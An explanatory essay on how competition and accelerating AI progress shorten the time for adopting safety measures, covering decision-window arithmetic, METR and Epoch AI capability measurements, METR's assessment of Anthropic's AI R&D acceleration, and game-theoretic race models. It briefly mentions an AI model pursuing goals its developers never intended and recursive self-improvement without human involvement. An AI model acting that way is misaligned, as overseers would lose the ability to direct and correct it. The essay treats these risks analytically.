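# Competition and the Time Left to Set Safety Measures for Advanced AI

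## What a decision window is and what closes it

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models existing at a given time, released or not. A handful of well-funded companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each generation can do things in programming, scientific research and finding security flaws that the previous one could not. The same abilities could cause serious harm. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a model might pursue a goal its developers never intended. Governments, companies and researchers have responded with safety measures, which are rules, tests, commitments or technical safeguards meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI.

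Much of the argument about these measures concerns time. The companies compete, and so do the countries that host them. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, and pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. If racing brings dangerous capabilities sooner while legislatures and standards bodies work no faster than before, a measure that would have worked may arrive too late. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about whether this is happening and how much of it is due to competition.

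### Two clocks

A decision window is the period in which an institution can still adopt a safety measure and have it take effect before the measure becomes useless, far costlier or politically impossible. Whether the institution manages it depends on two lengths of time. Let C be the time until the window closes. Let R be the response time, which runs from the moment the institution recognises a problem to the moment it has a measure in force. The margin is then

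M = C − R

Suppose, for example, that a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away at the current rate of progress, and that a legislature needs 15 months to bring a testing rule into force. The legislature then has a margin of 9 months, which is how long it could wait before starting and still be in time. If progress runs 1.9 times as fast, a figure discussed later with the evidence on AI's recent pace, the dangerous level is only 24 / 1.9 = 12.6 months away, and the margin falls to 12.6 − 15 = −2.4 months. The rule would then come 2.4 months late even if the legislature started today and worked as fast as before. The margin reaches zero when progress is 24 / 15 = 1.6 times as fast. Beyond that, only a faster response or slower development can bring it back above zero.

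C and R must be measured from the same moment. Since R starts when someone recognizes the problem, any months that pass before then must be subtracted from C. In the slower of the two cases, a 10-month delay in recognition would reduce the margin from 9 months to −1.

Nobody knows C exactly, either. Suppose the capability is equally likely to be 12, 24 or 36 months away. The average margin is still 9 months, but the rule comes too late in one of the three cases. An estimate of the margin therefore needs a range as well as a midpoint.

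### When a capability arrives, and when it spreads

The arrival of a dangerous capability is the most obvious thing that can close a decision window. A rule that requires tests before a company builds a certain kind of model has to be in force before the first such model exists. The deadline therefore depends on the fastest developer, and racing brings it nearer. Outsiders may not notice when it passes, because a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it.

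A capability can also spread too widely to be recalled. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall the copies once they are published. This deadline depends on when the followers, rather than the leader, reach the dangerous level. If developers of open-weight models reach it six months after the leader in the faster case above (again an invented number), the capability spreads after 18.6 months, which leaves a 15-month response 3.6 months to spare. So a measure that protects people against widespread misuse, such as requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders, could still be in time when the testing rule is already too late.

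The spread of AI models changes the regulator's job as well as its deadline. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on environmental and safety regulation, counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes of risk management. It attributes this partly to the risk being concentrated in relatively few facilities, or in highly standardised ones, run by technically competent organisations. Frontier AI is somewhat similar while a handful of laboratories hold the models, but it no longer will be once there are copies on thousands of private machines.

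### Entrenchment and the Collingridge dilemma

Some windows close with no event to mark the date. Businesses build products on a technology, investors pay for infrastructure, workers and customers adjust, and each group gains a reason to resist change. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the resulting problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

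In terms of the two clocks, the dilemma is a conflict between recognition and C, because the technology becomes entrenched during the same months a regulator needs to learn what to regulate.

Entrenchment seems to make a technology increasingly expensive to control, but not impossible. Collingridge himself wrote only "costly and slow", and the record of the following decades supports that wording. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of pollution and safety regulation and finds that controls usually lagged and then caught up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Advocates of control often lost at first, but their case grew stronger as the harm grew and as engineers showed that remedies were affordable.

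The article, though, counts lagging and then catching up as success only where the delay brings no sudden collapse or irreversible change. Regulators in the pollution cases also already understood how the pollutants did their damage, even when the technology emitting them was new, an advantage they may not have with AI. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and that description fits general-purpose AI rather well.

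Collingridge proposed ways to manage the dilemma rather than simply recommending early regulation. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and managing entrenchment as it develops. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies. The remedies make it easier to act late, and they also apply to rules themselves, since an early rule can become entrenched too. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for urgent action but includes a warning that the European Union's AI Act may be premature and may lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops.

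### The pacing problem

Arrival, spread and entrenchment all affect C. Legal scholars have worried at least as much about R. They call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the "pacing problem". The name is confusing here because "pacing" in the AI debate means slowing the technology down.

The standard collection on the subject is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Andrew Askland's introduction describes how the lag arises. Lawmakers draft a privacy rule around a "snapshot" of an information technology, the technology changes, and the rule no longer covers the practice that worried them. Gary Marchant's chapter gives an example from US air pollution law. Congress tied its clean-air requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, even though the same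 statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies are developing ever faster while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. If that holds for AI, both trends shrink the margin, and the example above was too optimistic in keeping R fixed at 15 months.

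But law could lag behind every technology by years and still arrive before the harm became irreversible, as it roughly did with car exhausts. The pacing problem is a reason to expect R to be long, but whether R is too long depends on how it compares with C. For that comparison, the measured durations of AI legislation, covered later, matter more than the general pattern.

### Kingdon's policy window

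The political scientist John Kingdon used the word "window" in a different sense in his 1984 study of how the United States federal government came to act on some problems and not others. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out his theory with its original wording. Three "streams" run largely independently. In the first, attention jumps from problem to problem, often after a dramatic event. In the second, specialists slowly work proposals into a form that others will accept. In the third, elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from interest groups change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is the short period when all three come together, so that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have the motive and opportunity to adopt it.

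Most such windows close before anyone has used them. Attention shifts faster than people can draft proposals, so those who succeed tend to have one ready beforehand. As Kingdon puts it, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The newsletter writer gabsherm applies this point to AI safety in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, arguing that the proposals exist but the groundwork to get them heard quickly is missing. Drafting a proposal in advance reduces R by the time the drafting takes.

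Policy windows close for very different reasons than technical ones. The Commons Social Change Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* reproduces a summary of Kingdon's list of causes, none of which depends on whether the danger has come closer: the problem seems to have gone away, people think the effort is going nowhere, a crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones.

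Policy windows also reopen. Hudson's *Policy Windows* reproduces a passage explaining that Kingdon took the metaphor from space flight, where a crew that misses its launch window waits for the alignment to return. An advocate who misses a vote can likewise wait for the next scandal or election. Waiting doesn't help someone who has missed a technical deadline, because the capability will still exist when the next political opportunity arrives. Political windows also need not be short. Zahariadis's *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams* drops the usual assumption that they are brief and uses American national security policy to examine what happens when one stays open continuously.

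A policy window can open because a technical one has closed. A serious accident often gets politicians' attention, and the Centre for Future Generations fears that meaningful international cooperation on AI may become feasible only after incidents grave enough to force leaders together.

So AI safety has several decision windows, one for each measure. A measure has to pass during a political opening and take effect before the technical deadline after which it would no longer work. Suppose, in another invented example, that a legislature is willing to act only between month 6 and month 10, passes a law in month 10, and needs eight more months to put it into force. The law takes effect in month 18, which is in time if the dangerous capability arrives at 24 months but too late if it arrives at 12.6 months, even though the legislature acted equally fast in both cases.

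### OpenAI's statement of September 2026

Current appeals to a closing window tend not to distinguish between these things. A prominent example is *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, 2026, by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements that scale with a model's capabilities, endorsed four California bills, and called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop.

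The title and closing lines describe a window in Kingdon's sense. Lehane writes that it is "open, for now", that several serious proposals are taking shape in Congress, and that Congress should act before it adjourns. Earlier in the essay, however, he describes "a closing window to establish durable safeguards before AI capabilities outpace the institutions" that govern them. That deadline is technical and doesn't depend on when Congress adjourns. Lehane compares it to what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called a "defenders window", the limited period in which frontier AI can help people secure critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities spread widely. Lehane also mentions entrenchment, but only as something badly designed regulation might do for incumbent companies.

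Mixing the two worries matters because they call for different remedies. If the worry is that Congress will lose interest, a quick and imperfect law is a sensible goal, and Lehane does ask for action over "policy perfection". If the worry is what the models will be able to do, the date the law takes effect matters more than the date it passes, and a weak law could use up the political opening without meeting the deadline. Lehane doesn't estimate how much time is left in either case. As evidence of urgency, Lehane cites the capabilities of OpenAI's model Astra, early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement). Lehane adds that the fully autonomous form is not happening today. This evidence suggests that C may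 be shrinking, but it can't establish whether C is now smaller than R.

Lehane also speaks for OpenAI, which has a great deal at stake. The rules it proposes would apply to its closest rivals as well as to itself, and a single federal standard would spare it a patchwork of state laws. Lehane is open about part of the commercial logic, writing that strong safeguards are part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption requires. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described leading AI companies as having moved from begging for regulation to promoting the policies they needed to keep growing and beat China. Lehane explains the move back toward regulation, at least for some of the California bills, by saying that OpenAI reconsidered them after a recent jump in capabilities. That may well be true, but one would expect a company to write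 the same thing if the politics had shifted.

None of this makes the claim false, and the essay partly goes against OpenAI's interest by accepting mandatory rules and the possibility of halting development. A better reason for caution is how often people announce such moments. In the summer of 2025, Kauffman's *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* reported that Congress faced a "narrowing window" and a rare political alignment that veterans did not expect to last. In February 2026, Lehane's *AI raises the stakes for national security* called the moment a "turning point". By September the window had either reopened or never closed. Such repetition is normal because political openings come and go, but it doesn't help estimate the technical deadline, which has to be estimated from the models themselves.

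## How fast AI capabilities are advancing

Estimating when a dangerous capability will arrive requires a measure of AI progress that keeps the same scale for years. Few tests last that long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly and researchers have to write a harder test with a different scale. Two kinds of measure partly avoid this problem. The time horizon rates a model by the length of task it can complete, and a capability index combines many tests into one score. Both show progress speeding up in 2024. For the period since late 2025, the best evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic, and most of it is secret.

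### The time horizon and its ceiling

In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. One can write the curve as

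P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for a task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7 (an invented value). The curve then gives it about an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

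The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier work.

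On the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. A 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, a 131-day doubling time by about 7, and an 89-day doubling time by about 17.

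Some of the steepening came from the new tasks, since the models hadn't changed. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

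METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models came to fail very few, so the estimates became less precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), in which METR's David Rein calls the measurement extremely noisy. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

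The time horizon can show that the strongest models of spring 2026 had passed roughly 16 hours, but not by how much. It would barely distinguish a model at 20 hours from one at 100, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether progress sped up again in 2026.

### The acceleration of 2024

A capability index is calculated from models' right and wrong answers across many tests, without measuring how long people take on tasks. The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index covering only mathematics. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, so it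 can add a hard new test without resetting the scale, provided that enough models have taken both the new test and the older ones.

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tested whether progress since 2023 fits a straight line. It used four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then extended the early part by one observation and repeated the test.

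The choice of data can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. For instance, if companies release models more often, a chart of releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore ran its analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusion each time. One version used only models that beat all earlier ones, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every calendar day a value, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a line between consecutive records.

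Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI separately found that growth in its main index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

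WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The series is also too short to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

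It also couldn't determine a growth rate, because several accelerating curves fit any given measure well. These curves are similar over the past but diverge enormously afterwards. One of the eight candidates, a hyperbola, goes to infinity on a finite date.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Companies finish models months before releasing them and never release some, which leaves another gap in the public record. METR got a rare view of the period before release at Anthropic, where its staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's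 models, mostly for analysing data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes test scores for internal models, training compute in several domains, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. The internal models included three that finished training between July and October, identified in the report only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

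METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's progress on it since October 2025 has been an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

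This is in addition to the break that Epoch AI found in 2024, since METR's baseline period starts just before that break. Multiplying the two would be wrong, though, because one describes the best model from any developer and the other describes a single company on a slightly different index.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR attributes its own higher figure to newer, unreleased internal models. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump around Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

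METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though compute could still be responsible for much of Anthropic's steady progress. Outsiders who judge progress by counting chips would therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is a share of the added speed, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would be running at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR inferred this split from interviews, internal data and the elimination of other explanations, not from an experiment. Staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

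METR had expected less acceleration. It writes that a large acceleration would be surprising because research normally meets diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably to make up for both. METR also found no significant bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

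### How far to trust the doubling

The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one way of doing the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

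METR also worries that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises similar possibilities about the jump in early 2026, which could be a fluke, a company catching up, or the result of extra compute. METR's finding makes extra compute less likely. Catching up is harder to dismiss, and a company that is catching up improves quickly without advancing the frontier as fast.

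The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, as Epoch AI's measures do, so it may overstate the improvement in ordinary work. But METR lists reasons it could instead understate progress, including that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the index's growth has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

Redaction is the hardest of these problems for an outsider to get around. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and state which of them rested on hidden material, but readers have to trust its judgement of that material, and METR's own staff disagreed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that details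 of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that competition makes the pace of AI progress harder for the public to check.

Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. Its chief executive was also calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the same news supports that call. But the company's statements had been more cautious than METR's. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

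The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little as a measurement, but a company can write a number like 2 into its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What staff estimates can and can't show

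Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

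A randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), gives good reason to doubt even the individual figure. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or barred for each task. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

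That trial used early-2025 tools, and its finding of a slowdown is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that a follow-up pointed towards a speedup, but that it no longer trusted the design. Many developers now refused to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the experiment. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the follow-up would tend to understate the benefit. The trial's lesson about self-reports still holds, since they were wrong by a wide margin in the one setting where METR could compare them with measured times. METR (2026) drew on this research in May when it criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's risk report. It also criticised the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

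Even if a twelvefold gain is accurate, a company might move only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 54%, of the original time, so the researcher works 1.85 times as fast. Waiting for chips to run experiments slows research further, however quickly people write the code.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of such claims. A true fourfold acceleration would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, without AI, could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thinks an acceleration that large is very unlikely, but would expect transformative AI much sooner if it were real.

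Counts of computer code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, the METR researcher, agrees that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. His estimate of what it does imply depends on how easily extra code can substitute for the other parts of the job, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

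Tests of specific research tasks are more informative, at least until models master them. In one test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that results rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. By August, Anthropic reported that its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). METR's time horizon measure had the same problem three months earlier.

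Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) for tracking the research process directly, for example through the share of research spending that goes to capital. Anthropic has started to publish similar measures. Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work and takes part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). These figures are consistent with METR's description of AI as mostly an assistant. They don't measure how much faster the work goes, since a model could lead a quarter of the projects while people still do the slowest steps.

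### From faster scores to an earlier date

Even if Anthropic's scores are rising 1.9 times as fast, a dangerous capability won't necessarily arrive in 1/1.9 of the time.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 160, the yearly gain in score has doubled. But if the step from 140 to 160 is no larger in real ability than the step from 130 to 140, ability has not improved any faster. Lewis accepts that higher scores usually indicate better models, but not that they measure how much better those models are.

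That is a serious problem for anyone claiming that AI itself is improving twice as fast as before. It matters less for estimating dates. If a dangerous capability appears at a score of 170, it appears on the day a model reaches 170, however the scale below 170 is stretched. Forecasting that day requires a stable link between the capability and the score, and a trend that continues until a model reaches 170.

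The link is probably strongest for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack works, much as it checks the programming and mathematics in the indexes. It is weaker for abilities that depend on laboratory skill or on dealing with people over a long time. The 1.9 is therefore weaker evidence about AI-designed pathogens than about cyberattacks. Nobody knows what score corresponds to danger in either field.

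Such estimates also depend on the trend lasting. In the previous section's example, a capability 24 months away at the old pace arrived after 12.6 months at 1.9 times that pace. If the faster pace lasts only eight more months and then falls back to the old one, those eight months cover 15.2 months of progress at the old pace. The remaining progress takes another 8.8 months, so the capability arrives after 16.8 months. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the capability arrives in less than 12.6 months.

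METR's various estimates give quite different dates for the same invented capability:

| Pace compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Months until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result across METR's analysis choices | 21.8 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 17.1 |
| 1.9 | METR's main measurement | 12.6 |
| 2.9 | Highest result across METR's analysis choices | 8.3 |

The legislature in that example needed 15 months and could keep up as long as progress was no more than 1.6 times as fast. METR's estimates fall on both sides of 1.6, and its 95% interval includes it. The rule would be late under the main estimate but have about two months to spare under the figure for all developers.

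For estimating when a capability will first arrive anywhere, the row for all developers is in principle the better one, because the date depends on whichever developer is fastest. But METR had inside access only to Anthropic. If other companies' unreleased models have also pulled ahead of their public ones, 1.4 is too low.

### Forecasts

Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether the recent trend will continue. The article *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 revision, gives a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But it expects growth in the time horizon to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and can't keep doing so once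 that training takes up a large share of total compute.

METR's November findings are some evidence against a slowdown that early, at least at Anthropic. Many people shifted towards earlier dates in response, thezvi reports. Thezvi writes that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, although the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. The same article quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the last tasks to automate are no harder than the first.

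Company insiders give dates only a little later. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that recursive self-improvement had a 60% chance of occurring by the end of 2028, according to Futunn. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong. Both companies have information that outsiders lack, but they also benefit when investors believe their claims.

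## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

Some leaders of AI companies warn in public that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, while their companies spend billions of dollars to build it sooner. They may not mean what they say, but game theory offers another explanation, in which every developer would prefer a slower race and still has a reason to hurry. Several researchers have worked this out in mathematical models, which reduce each company to a few numbers and assume that it does whatever serves it best, given what its rivals do. These models can show that certain assumptions lead to a race, but not that real companies fit those assumptions, and their risk figures are calculated rather than observed.

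### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

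A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all teams start with the same level of safety. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team is then better off by e. The gain from cutting safety is therefore εse/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The team keeps cutting while the gain exceeds the cost, and the two balance at

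s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if µ is larger than en. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone.

The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness does damage only if that team wins. The more rivals a team has, the less likely it is to win, and the less it expects to lose by being careless. When enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) are both 1, two teams settle at half of complete safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle at one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams raises them to complete safety. A larger µ also helps, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

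The model's strangest result concerns information. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. Its safety ends up at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The formulas give these risks when µ is 4 and e is 1:

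| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little (a small µ), full information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

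The 2013 result that knowing rivals' progress adds danger depends largely on an extreme assumption, that the smallest lead guarantees victory. The article *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* studies races in which a lead only improves the odds. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. It also finds that rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners if they are close. The 2013 result is therefore a weak argument for secrecy in AI, where luck, chips and different technical approaches all affect who gets ahead.

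### Racing for something with negative value

Unlike *Racing to the Precipice*, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for the possibility that a working AI is not worth having. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises.

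They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains why in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so if others are racing, it may as well race too and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that each of two firms loses 150 in a catastrophe no matter who causes it, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50%. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because its expected payoff would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25. But if a rival is going ahead regardless, a firm that stays out can expect −75, because it still faces the catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. If it competes and wins half the time, it can expect 0.5 × 0.5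 × 100 − 75 = −50. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI, which would leave them at 0, but if one goes ahead, the other does better by competing than by staying out. Competing would still be better if it raised the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 60%, since the firm could then expect −70.

In the simplest version of the example, the firm faces the loss of 75 whether it joins or not, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on the same reasoning and adds that the first to reach AGI would gain total dominance, and that a competitor who regards coming second as an infinite loss will rationally remove its own safeguards. That conclusion follows almost automatically from assuming an infinite loss, because no finite risk can outweigh it. The version by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more persuasive because it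 needs only a large prize and a danger that nobody can escape by staying out.

In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI riskier depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may go partly into safety and reduce the risk, so limiting computing power, a popular remedy, could increase it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Companies in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

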